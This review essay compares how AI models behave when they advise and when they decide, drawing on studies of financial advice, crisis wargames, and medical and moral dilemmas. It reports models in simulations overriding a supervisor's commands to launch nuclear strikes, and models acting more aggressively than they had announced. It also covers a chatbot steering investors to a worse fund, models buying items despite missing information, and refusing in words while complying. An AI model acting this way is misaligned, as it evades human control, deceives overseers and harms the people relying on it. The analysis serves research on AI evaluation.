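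An adviser usually makes recommendations about other people's money, while the "investor" in an experiment may be playing with its own. The effect of whose money is at stake can be mistaken for an effect of deciding rather than advising. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* by offering nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even-odds gamble worth ten tokens on average. The model always made the choice, but it played for itself, for a human whose preferences it had to estimate, or for another AI system.

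Five of the nine models were more cautious when playing for a human than when playing for themselves. Claude Opus 5 would trade the gamble for about 8.0 guaranteed tokens when it played for a person and 9.1 when it played for itself. For Kimi K3, the figures were 7.8 and 9.6. GPT-5.6's figure was 9.5 in every case, which on this scale corresponds to simply maximising the average payoff.

If an experiment compared Opus investing its own tokens with Opus advising a client, the adviser would probably look more cautious even if the authority to decide had no effect. The sums also have to match, because Opus was more cautious at higher stakes in a separate test. It gave up about 5% of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk when $10 was at stake, and about 15% at $10 million.

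In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) tested recommendations instead. They told GPT-5 that it was a recommendation system for valued customers and asked it to divide a budget between two risky assets. When it had no record of the customer's past choices, it recommended whatever maximised the expected return. GPT-5.6 did much the same when it chose for itself in the token game. This hints that the role has only a small effect on OpenAI's recent models in problems that reduce to arithmetic, but the two results come from different models and tasks.

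Models tend to advise cautiously when they are given a client's age, income and worries. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, described ten fictional wealthy clients to 190 private-banking advisers and asked them to pick one of seven portfolios for each, from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest). They later gave the same cases to GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite, both now old models. The advisers' average pick was 3.68, compared with 3.50 for GPT-4o and 2.53 for Gemini. Each step down the scale lowered the client's expected return by roughly one percentage point a year.

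Some prompts gave the model a professional adviser's profile, including age, experience and personal investments, and told it to disregard any bias these might create. GPT-4o's average fell to 2.81, while Gemini's rose to 3.02. The models were advisers throughout, but adding a profile they were told not to be biased by shifted their averages in opposite directions, by about half a step or more.

The study also recorded how the human professionals invested for themselves. They held 41% of their own money in shares, while their real clients held 28%. This gap is consistent with a role effect, in which people take more risk when the choice is wholly their own, but it doesn't isolate the effect of authority, because the clients were often very rich (37% had more than $30 million) and had needs of their own. The models had no personal portfolios to compare with their advice.

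### When somebody else picks the recommendation

The studies so far examined what the model would suggest. A bank that sells its own funds may prefer to choose the model's suggestion in advance. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested how well a chatbot could sell people the worse of two funds.

Each investor in the experiment, which the University of Bayreuth team ran online, received 100 units of play money in each of six periods and chose a fixed amount, x, to invest each time. They then picked one of two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A took a commission of 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units and 3%. The final value was

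(x − commission) × (1 − final fee) × market growth

Market growth is the same for both funds, so the better choice depends only on x, the amount invested. For somebody investing 45 units, the first two terms give 43 × 0.91 ≈ 39.1 for Fund A and 39 × 0.97 ≈ 37.8 for Fund B, so A is better. For somebody investing 100, they give 89.2 and 91.2, so B is better. B becomes the better choice above about 67 units. The answer doesn't depend on taste or risk appetite, so mistakes are easy to count.

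Among investors who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Investors who did receive advice talked to a human or a chatbot that the experimenters had randomly assigned to promote one fund. The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, got this assignment in its instructions. Human advisers got a bonus if the investor chose the assigned fund.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
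| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The bank's customers knew that their choice could earn the bank a bonus, but not which fund would earn it. This warning made no measurable difference. The professionals advised only 200 investors, so their apparent disadvantage compared with the chatbot is uncertain. Understanding the problem gave investors limited protection against the chatbot's influence. Among people who had invested enough for Fund B to be better, 87.7% chose it on their own, but only 48.4% did after the neutrally presented chatbot promoted Fund A.

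GPT-5 mini identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 tests when Greubel and colleagues replaced the sales instruction with a neutral request. An experimenter who compared the model's own purchases under neutral instructions with its advice under a sales instruction would therefore find a very large difference between the roles, all of it due to the instruction. The sales instruction would presumably bias the model's own purchases too.

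When a model has orders to favour the worse fund, limiting it to advice offers some protection. A model with authority to invest might buy that fund for everybody, whereas about a third of the people it advised still chose the better one. But nearly twice as many would have chosen the better fund without a chatbot.

### Comparing a model's trades with its advice

The obvious next step is to give one model the same client and market data in both roles, and compare the trades it makes with the trades it recommends. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published that experiment. Research on models that trade has mostly developed separately from research on models that advise, and the two use different measures of success.

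Trading studies usually measure profit. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that a simple trend-following rule made more money than every model it tested. The gap between two runs of one model was more than half the gap between the best and worst models, so a single trading record would be a poor basis for comparing the investor and adviser roles. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) examined six months of trading by two commercial systems and concluded that the settings around the model shaped the agents' behaviour more than the model's reasoning did. For example, a slider fixed how much the agents borrowed to trade, even as the riskiness of the market varied nearly sixfold.

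Studies of financial advice test whether the recommended portfolio suits the client. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), the models based their recommendations mostly on the client's stated tolerance for risk and gave little weight to age, income and the need for ready cash. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compares models' advice with what people already do, with a calculated optimum, and with advice from a more detailed prompt. It does not compare the advice with a portfolio that the model chose under its own authority.

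*Choose Your Agent* (2026) comes closer to comparing the two roles, using a bargaining game. As an adviser, the AI system proposed an offer or a reply that the player could change. As a delegate, it made the move and the player couldn't veto it. But players chose when to use the help. If they delegated the hard turns and asked for advice on the easy ones, the model would face different problems in each role.

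Shopping experiments can also leave researchers with no purchases to compare. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) studied how far 16 models would go towards buying clothes or booking hotels. When asked for a suggestion, the models only gave one, so the researchers told them that the user had delegated the purchase and that stopping at a recommendation would leave the job unfinished. Under those instructions, models bought items even when their own output noted that important product information was missing.

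That result suggests that a role effect of zero is not always good. Recommending a pair of shoes without knowing how wide they are may be harmless because the shopper can check, but buying them in a final sale may not be. A model that picks the same pair in both roles is consistent, but as decision-maker it should sometimes have asked before buying.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured how often models stop to check with the user in 156 scenarios, including purchases, emails and file changes. All ten models checked less often when they carried out a task with software tools than when they judged whether a proposed action should go ahead. The two conditions also differed in format, so the gap can't be attributed to role alone. Equivalent wordings of the same question could also change how often a model acted by as much as 52.5 points. But the same models followed explicit instructions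 about when to ask almost perfectly.

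## Military decisions: what crisis simulations show about each role

In a *wargame*, players act as governments or commanders and decide what to do in an invented crisis. Researchers have begun to give these parts to language models and count how often they choose threats, strikes and nuclear weapons. Some games put the model in charge of a country, and others ask it to advise one. None of the seven studies compared here changes only who has final authority, so none measures how the role itself affects the model's choices. Several keep the role fixed and change something else, and those changes alone can move a model from almost never launching a nuclear weapon to almost always launching one.

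### Models that run a country

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a game that two of the later studies adapted. In each simulation, one model ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days without human oversight. The prompt told the model that it was a decision-maker and that its actions would have real-world consequences. It chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm.

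The researchers gave each action a score, from −2 for de-escalation through 28 for violence to 60 for a nuclear strike, and added up the scores. All five models escalated at the start, and scores in some runs jumped by more than 50% in a single day, with no pattern the researchers could predict. GPT-3.5's scores rose most steeply, from an average of 10.2 to 26.0 in a scenario with no initial conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in roughly 0.2% of their actions and GPT-4-Base in about 7%.

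The score is a sum, so a nation that takes many actions can score higher than a more violent one that takes few. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-4 took no violent action and averaged 9.8. Llama-2-Chat chose violence or nuclear weapons in nearly 3% of its actions but averaged 4.4, largely because it took about a third as many actions.

Rivera and colleagues tested only models that act on their own, though they thought models that advise people were probably safer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 follow-up found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Requiring a supervisor's approval is therefore not a safeguard if the software still lets the model launch without it.

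In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether ordinary users could make the models escalate less. They ran the same game with one small model, Mistral-7B, which again controlled the nations. Reducing the model's randomness setting from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

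Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They chose Mistral as a hard test because it had little safety training and they expected it to escalate quickly. But its score before any intervention was 6.4, lower than GPT-4's 9.8 and GPT-3.5's 20.9 in the earlier version of the game. The score also ignores whether a nation achieved its goals, as they acknowledge, so a government that surrendered immediately would get a very good score.

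### Choosing targets

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted the game to measure which targets a model would choose, because escalation isn't always wrong but deliberately bombing a hospital full of civilians is. Six nations, all run by the same model, fought over 14 turns after one of them had launched a surprise attack. The prompt described the model as the "decision authority" of its nation. The 30 available actions included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

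| Model | Games with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.9 |

These are small numbers for a game that allows up to 252 actions besides messages, but the descriptions of the civilian strikes stated the harm plainly. The one for a residential city, for example, mentioned widespread civilian casualties. The strikes also became more common over time, with at least one nation attacking a civilian target in 2.5% of the first four turns and 25% of the last five.

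Drinkall also estimated how many civilians each type of strike would kill. The average for strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 early in the game to 27.7 late in the game. The estimates are based on the three deadliest recent attacks found for each type of target, so they are useful for comparing models but would overstate the toll of a typical strike.

Drinkall presents these results as evidence that models might suggest unlawful strikes when they assist commanders. That may be true, but the models in the game weren't assisting anyone. Half of the options they could choose from were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human comparison group.

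### National leaders with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, including one in which each model faced a copy of itself. On each turn, both leaders secretly chose from a 30-step ladder of actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

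GPT-5.2's average combines very different results from games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the games differed in story as well as time limit. The samples are also small, since each model played only 14 sides in total.

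GPT-5.2's record of all-out war is also misleading because both times the model reached that level, it had chosen a lower step and the game's random "accident" rule raised it to the top. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. An experiment on roles would need to count the model's choices separately from the game's random changes to them.

The models also announced what they intended to do on each turn, but they didn't have to do it. At the higher levels of escalation, Claude usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. The announcements went to an enemy and bluffing was part of the game, so this doesn't mean that Claude would mislead a commander it was advising.

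### Models that advise

Of these studies, only *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares AI systems with people. In its crisis game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams responded to a confrontation between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams recommended actions to the president in two rounds, choosing from 21 possible actions across the two rounds. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of human players in the same game.

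The models were therefore unusual advisers, because their task was to imitate what human advisers would recommend. GPT-3.5's choices didn't differ detectably from the experts' on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4's on 10, and GPT-4o's on 9. However, the models were poor at imitating particular people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the recommendations.

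Even within the adviser role, the setup affected how aggressive the models' recommendations were. Having them write out a discussion between the players made their recommendations more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts. The president's priorities were to protect American personnel, then the ships, and then to avoid escalation. Adding these to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to recommend firing at Chinese vessels, despite the aim of avoiding escalation.

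In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) described the model as "an advisor on nuclear decision-making" and asked it to recommend one option. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and varying the countries and some of the wording turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times.

About half of the scenarios concern escalation and offer five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The models recommended one of the nuclear options in between 8% (ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (GLM-4.7) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

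The advice depended heavily on which country the model was advising. Averaged across models, the nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy, since some states plan to threaten nuclear use early in a war.

Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of pressure by adding two sentences to each escalation scenario. One described the situation as a threat to the country's survival, and the other mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, often by reporting that some people were advocating one. Together, the sentences significantly raised the rate of nuclear options for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The researchers didn't test the survival sentence alone, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the danger and how much from other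 people's opinions.

### Asking the same question five times

A model gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation prompt only 43% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, at 72%, and DeepSeek the least, at 25%. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, its answers included both no escalation and a nuclear option.

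Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options before every run, so some of the disagreement could come from their order. The effect of order was probably modest. If it had no effect, each of the five positions would attract about 20% of the answers, and the actual shares ranged from 16.5% to 22.7%.

Gemini gave the most stable answers but also recommended nuclear use most often, so a consistent model isn't necessarily a cautious one. DeepSeek was less consistent, and 78% of its nuclear recommendations came on prompts where other runs had given a non-nuclear answer. Someone who asked DeepSeek only once would have little idea whether a nuclear threat was its usual advice.

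This may give an adviser arrangement an advantage even if the model chooses no better as an adviser. An officer can ask again, notice that the answer has changed, and distrust both answers. But an officer who wants a strike can also keep asking until the model recommends one. The check also doesn't require a human, because software could run the deciding model five times and block any action on which the runs disagree.

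Reducing the randomness in a model's answers would make them look more stable. In Elbaum and Panter's game, it narrowed the range of average scores from about 1–12 to about 1–5. But it mostly makes the model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is good.

### The same model at nearly 0% and 100%

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses a game to show how much a model's recommendations can change while it remains an adviser. The model is a "strategic advisor" to Alpha, a fictional country whose leaders expect it to win. Alpha has nuclear weapons and its opponent doesn't. After nine rounds of scripted escalation, the model picks a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch that wins the game immediately with no retaliation. The prompt never mentions civilians or ethics, and it presents the task as an academic game because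 several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

GPT-5.2 launched in every run with the English prompt, even when Alpha was already certain to win. As an adviser in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, it had recommended nuclear use in fewer than 0.01% of its escalation answers.

| Study | Role given to the model | Options | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
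| Rivera and colleagues | Decision-maker for each nation | 27 actions | Escalation score | All five models escalated at the start |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Simulated team of advisers to the president | 21 actions over two rounds | Difference from experts' choices | No detectable difference on 9 to 16 actions, depending on the model |
| Elbaum and Panter | Decision-maker for each nation | 27 actions | Escalation score | 48% lower with less randomness, 57% lower with a de-escalation prompt |
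| Drinkall | Decision-maker for each nation | 30 actions, half of them strikes | Civilian strikes per game | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Payne | Decision-maker, as a national leader | 30-step ladder | Games in which the model used tactical nuclear weapons | 64% to 86% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser | Five options for escalation | Answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use | 8% to 23%, nearly all threats |
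| Touchent | Adviser, told to win | Levels 0 to 10 | Runs ending in a nuclear launch, English prompt | 0% to 100%, depending on the model and scenario |

The last three studies all include GPT-5.2, but their results can't be used to calculate the effect of its role because the games differ in almost every respect. As decision-maker, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games. That is 64 points above its rate as adviser in the benchmark, which would suggest that authority makes the model far more dangerous, but 36 points below its rate as adviser in Touchent's game, which would suggest that authority makes it safer.

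A percentage of games isn't comparable with a percentage of answers, because a long game gives the model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 6% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, independently of the others, it would do so in 1 − 0.94¹⁶ ≈ 63% of games. The same behavior could therefore seem reluctant in a single-question benchmark and reckless in a long game.

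Details unrelated to authority also had large effects within Touchent's game. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with the English prompt and in none with the Japanese one. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37%. The effect isn't universal, since five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

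### From a simulated war to a real one

A model that escalates in a simulation would not necessarily give advice that escalates a real crisis, although people often assume it would. In a realistic example from Elbaum and Panter, a staff officer at the US military's European Command gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. Several things would have to be true for the simulations to show that the model's advice to this officer is dangerous.

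Most of the frightening results come from simulations in which models act as governments. Those results would carry over to advice only if a model recommended to an officer roughly what it would do if it were running a country itself, and nobody has shown that it would. Studies of models as advisers offer some direct evidence of risk, but their estimates of its size differ.

The officer's question would also have to resemble the game. The officer probably wouldn't give the model a list of options in which half are air strikes, or tell it that a nuclear launch wins immediately. A fixed list can also leave out the advice a model would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics the researchers tested, the alternatives models proposed usually combined the listed options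 or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

In the games run by Rivera and colleagues and by Drinkall, the same model controlled every country, so any tendency to answer threats with threats could reinforce itself. The totals from those games describe a world in which every government has handed control to the same model. A model advising one government might start a spiral of threats or be drawn into one, but we can't estimate how likely that is from these totals.

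The officer and the commander would then have to act on the advice. None of these simulations includes a person who can reject the model's proposals, though a separate experiment with West Point cadets studies how people respond to recommendations.

Finally, the advice would have to be worse than what the humans would have done without it, and human experts escalate too. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, expert teams that had de-escalated in the first round still acted aggressively in the second 65% of the time. Simulated teams in the same position did so 73% of the time with GPT-4, 85% with GPT-3.5 and 86% with GPT-4o. The margins of error are wide, and GPT-4's overlaps considerably with the experts'. This is some evidence that the older models were more aggressive than the experts, but the gap is much smaller than the models' behaviour alone would suggest.

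The reassuring inference has the same weaknesses as the alarming one. Elbaum and Panter showed that a short instruction made a model less aggressive when it was running invented countries, and then drew conclusions about models that suggest courses of action to officials. The instruction might not have the same effect on a model's advice.

The evidence does show that models can recommend a nuclear threat or strike when the wording, the options or the goal encourages it, and that the same model may recommend something quite different when asked again. That is reason enough not to act on a single answer, even if we don't know whether models are more aggressive as advisers or as decision-makers.

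Researchers could test the effect of role directly without much difficulty, because Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios and prompts. They could make matched pairs by replacing "advisor" and "recommended action" with neutral wording and adding a sentence about who has the final say. The 76 escalation scenarios were enough to detect the four-point effect of the pressure sentences on GPT-5.2, so they could probably detect a role effect of similar size.

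## Medical and moral decisions: what a model recommends and what it says it would do

Doctors sometimes recommend one treatment to a patient and choose another for themselves, and a model might do something similar. A hospital could let a model read scans alone at night and use the same model for second opinions during the day. Nobody appears to have used matched pairs of prompts to compare how a model decides and how it advises on diagnosis, triage, treatment choice or end-of-life care. Most medical studies test only the adviser role. In studies of moral choices, researchers often ask the model what it would do, which is neither advice nor a decision.

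### Reading a scan alone or after a doctor

The closest medical comparison is between two prompts in the radiology experiment by Chappidi and colleagues. In one, GPT-4o read the reports alone as "a doctor". In the other, it gave a second opinion after a doctor had found no clot, and it missed four more blood clots than when it read alone.

Only those four reports changed, all from "clot" to "no clot". If the prompts made no real difference and four answers changed by chance, all four would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%. This would be weak evidence of a difference between a sole reader and an adviser even if the prompts had said who had the final say.

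A clinician's reasoning can substantially change what a model recommends. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested eight models, some in several versions, as advisers on 61 published hospital cases. The model and the clinician shared at least three recommended next steps in 20.3% of simulations before the model saw the clinician's reasoning, and in 53.8% afterwards. Some of that reasoning was deliberately misleading. Giving models more computation when answering reduced how often they repeated the clinician's harmful suggestions by 58% to 84%, depending on how severe the harm was.

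This matters when a doctor signs off on a model's answer, because a doctor who shares a mistaken theory with the model may get it back as what looks like an independent recommendation. Trials that give doctors wrong advice test the reverse, which is how advice influences doctors. A model working alone would avoid repeating the doctor's mistake, but it would also lack the doctor's correct reasoning.

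A model's advice can also depend on who asks for it. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that may never burst. When the prompt described the patient in the third person, all three models gave a definite recommendation every time. When an anxious patient described the case in the first person, Claude declined to commit in 13 cases. All three models also recommended surgical clipping less often when the account was in the first person. The models were advisers throughout, so comparing a model that decides for a hospital with one that advises a frightened patient would mix the effect of having authority to decide with the effect of who is asking.

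In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), models again acted only as advisers, recommending whether patients should look after themselves, see a clinician, or have tests or a referral. Most were about as accurate as physicians on the original cases. But superficial changes to how a patient presented could alter the advice, much more so for some models than for others.

### Letting the model hand over the case

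A hospital might also let the model choose when to involve a clinician. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave Qwen, Gemini and GPT models 200 clinical cases with varying amounts of evidence. A model could make a diagnosis, ask for more information, or defer to a clinician. They also tested Qwen with only two options, deciding or abstaining. Compared with that version, the three-option version prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones.

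Here the model chooses which cases to decide and which to hand over. It may keep the easy ones, so comparing its accuracy on the two groups would reveal little about the effect of authority. A fairer test would take the cases the model chose to keep, send a random half to a clinician, and tell the model in advance which ones.

### Who holds authority in the story

In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 dilemmas about patients with rare diseases. Each offered two medically defensible actions that served different values, such as respecting a patient's wishes or sharing scarce resources fairly. In the stories, the decision belonged to a committee, a medical team or an individual. The model's own role did not vary, since every prompt told it to "make a decision" and answer with one letter.

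The value that the model chose was strongly associated with who made the decision in the story (0.504 on a scale from 0, no association, to 1, perfect association). Among OpenAI's GPT models, the odds of choosing the action that respected the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual had the final say as when a committee did. At that ratio, a model that chose autonomy in 30% of committee cases would choose it in about 71% of individual cases.

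Zhao and colleagues call this an "authority bias", but the available options also differed with the decision-maker. Of the GPT models' 357 answers to dilemmas that included an option serving justice, 324 were for dilemmas in which a committee made the decision. Even a model that chose at random would pick justice much more often in committee cases, because it was rarely an option in the others.

The autonomy result has a related problem, even though it includes only dilemmas where autonomy was an option. All 11 models favoured justice over the other values. Autonomy usually competed with justice in committee cases, but with values the models favoured less in individual cases. Much of the same pattern could therefore have appeared even if the decision-maker had no effect on the models' choices. To test this, researchers would need to keep each patient and pair of options the same and change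 only who has the final say. That would measure how the models respond to human authority, but researchers would need a separate change to test how they choose when they have the authority themselves.

### Blaming a patient without denying treatment

A *judgement–action gap* occurs when a model says an action is wrong if asked to assess it, but prefers or takes that action if asked to act. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) reports a finding that sounds similar but differs slightly.

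One study tested 12 models on cases in which two patients need the same kidney and one has a history of harmful behaviour, such as heavy drinking or smoking. Seven of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations. On a five-point scale, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, compared with 4.42 among human participants in an earlier study.

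In a related set of cases, humans and models had to either give the kidney to a specific patient or have the recipient chosen at random. Humans gave it to the patient without the harmful history 67.6% of the time. Models did so in 9.4% of answers with extended reasoning and 24.7% without it. Most model configurations picked the random option almost every time.

The models' answers are consistent, because they also rated it unfair to allocate the kidney based on past behaviour (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for humans). You can hold somebody responsible for drinking and still think they deserve an equal chance of treatment. But a doctor who heard only the model's view on responsibility might wrongly predict its recommendation.

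Hosseini and colleagues asked each model to answer as a simulated study participant and included no adviser condition. Their results therefore don't establish what a model would recommend to a transplant team or what it would do if it controlled a waiting list.

### "Is it right?" and "Do you report it?"

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used a whistleblowing case to separate moral judgements from predictions and stated intentions. Somebody witnesses a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative commit fraud, burglary or assault. The offence has four levels of severity, which in the fraud cases range from padding an expense claim by $20 to inventing $20,000 of costs.

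Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered three questions about these cases. Each question had 432 prompts, which covered every combination of severity and relationship in several wordings.

| Question | What it measures | Average share of answers favouring reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it right to report it? | Moral judgement | Above 90% |
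| Do people report it? | Prediction about humans | About 50% |
| Do you report it? | Stated intention | Above 90% |

The large gap, roughly 40 points, is between what models say they would do and what they expect people to do. When a burglar was the witness's best friend, for example, o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people wouldn't do it, citing loyalty. Models favoured reporting more often when the crime was severe and less often when the witness was close to the offender. The relationship affected their answers most when they were predicting human behaviour.

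The "you" in "Do you report it?" is ambiguous, though. The offender is the witness's friend, so a model that takes "you" to mean itself has nobody to be loyal to. Its high reporting rate may therefore be weak evidence of how it weighs loyalty against justice.

DeepSeek also gave usable answers to only 82% of the "Do you" prompts, compared with more than 99% for the other two questions. The paper mostly attributes missing answers to technical failures, but those should have affected all three questions about equally. Some of the missing answers may instead have been replies that an AI system can't witness a burglary.

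The six main models' judgements and intentions matched closely, but a follow-up test on four versions of OLMo, an open model, found larger gaps in two of them. One version considered reporting right in 76.5% of cases but said it would report in only 60.8%. For the other, the figures were 83.5% and 52.6%. The remaining two versions had gaps of less than three points.

None of these questions compares an adviser with a decision-maker. Judging that reporting is right differs somewhat from advising a frightened employee to do it, since the employee could lose their job. A model that says "I would report it" also hasn't reported anything to the police, so it can give the admirable answer without risking anything or harming anyone. In the experiments on tool calls, models sometimes refused a request in words while carrying it out, so a stated intention may be a poor guide to behaviour.

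*Mind the Gap*, an earlier conference abstract on the same dilemma, included the question "Would you advise them to report it?" The answers would show what the model advises, but the abstract gives no separate result for them. Comparing advice with decisions also requires an action that the model can take. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) provides this in scenarios where an agent has to act, or hold back, through a single tool call. In one scenario, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a developing leak. A whistleblowing experiment could similarly give the model a button that files a report, and tell it either that the report goes straight to the authorities or that the witness must approve it first.

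### Compromises in adviser and agent dilemmas

A June 2026 study, *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, included 156 adviser dilemmas and 151 agent dilemmas. Fifteen models and a group of people chose between two original actions, a compromise that kept part of both, and a "reframed" option that changed the problem, for example by involving someone the original left out. In both sets, the people and most models chose compromises most often. Reframed options were slightly more popular in the agent dilemmas than in the adviser dilemmas.

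The two sets differ in content because GPT-5 wrote the adviser dilemmas from film plots, while the agent dilemmas came from a collection about risky situations that AI systems might face. The researchers also measured which values the chosen options served. In the adviser dilemmas, adding the two new options reduced the share of choices that served freedom by 4.4 to 7.5 points for the seven models with published figures. In the agent dilemmas, that share barely changed (−0.3 to +2.4 points). This difference between the sets could easily be mistaken for an effect of the model's role.

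The human participants also showed a similar gap between the two sets. Their choices for freedom fell by 0.8 points in the adviser set and rose by 4.5 in the agent set, a gap of about five points, compared with about seven for the average model. The stories themselves therefore probably explain much of the gap between the two sets.

The two sets also differ in who wrote the added options. People wrote them for 48% of the adviser dilemmas and 59% of the agent dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote the rest. Models chose GPT-5's options about twice as often as human-written ones, so even if the role had no effect, they would choose an added option about 4.5 percentage points more often in the adviser set.

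The agent label can also be ambiguous. In an example from *MoReBench*, which draws on the same collection of AI-risk dilemmas, an AI system at a chess academy describes its students' growing dependence on its suggestions and asks, "Should I implement a gradual reduction". The model is meant to answer as that system, but it could just as easily read the prompt as another AI asking for advice.

### The preference for doing nothing

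Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in 2025 that language models had a stronger preference for inaction than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes their experiments, which began by comparing GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, including whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The models also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse the recommendation. The models showed both biases again in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit.

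The experiments tested advice, but the same bias toward inaction would have different consequences if the model had authority. Suppose a patient with a severe brain injury is on a ventilator, which will keep running until somebody orders it to stop. If the model is advising a doctor, it recommends waiting, and the doctor can disagree. If the model makes the decision itself, it issues no order and the ventilator keeps running. There may then be nothing to prompt anyone to review the choice.

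The role effect in this example is zero, because the model favours waiting in both roles. Only the chance that somebody notices the bias differs between them. The effect on the patient also depends on the default. If the hospital ended treatment after ten days unless somebody renewed it, the same bias would let treatment end.

A model that leans towards "no" tends to favour continuing treatment when asked "Should we stop treatment?" and stopping it when asked "Should we continue treatment?" A doctor might ask both questions and notice the contradiction, but software will usually use the same wording every time. A hospital that lets the model decide could reduce this problem by having the software use both wordings and send contradictory answers to a doctor.

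These biases don't determine every answer. In the whistleblowing study, newer models usually said "yes" to reporting, which is both an action and an affirmative answer. That dilemma has a fairly clear expected answer, unlike assisted suicide. The biases may come from chatbot training, since the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed them and the version without that training didn't.

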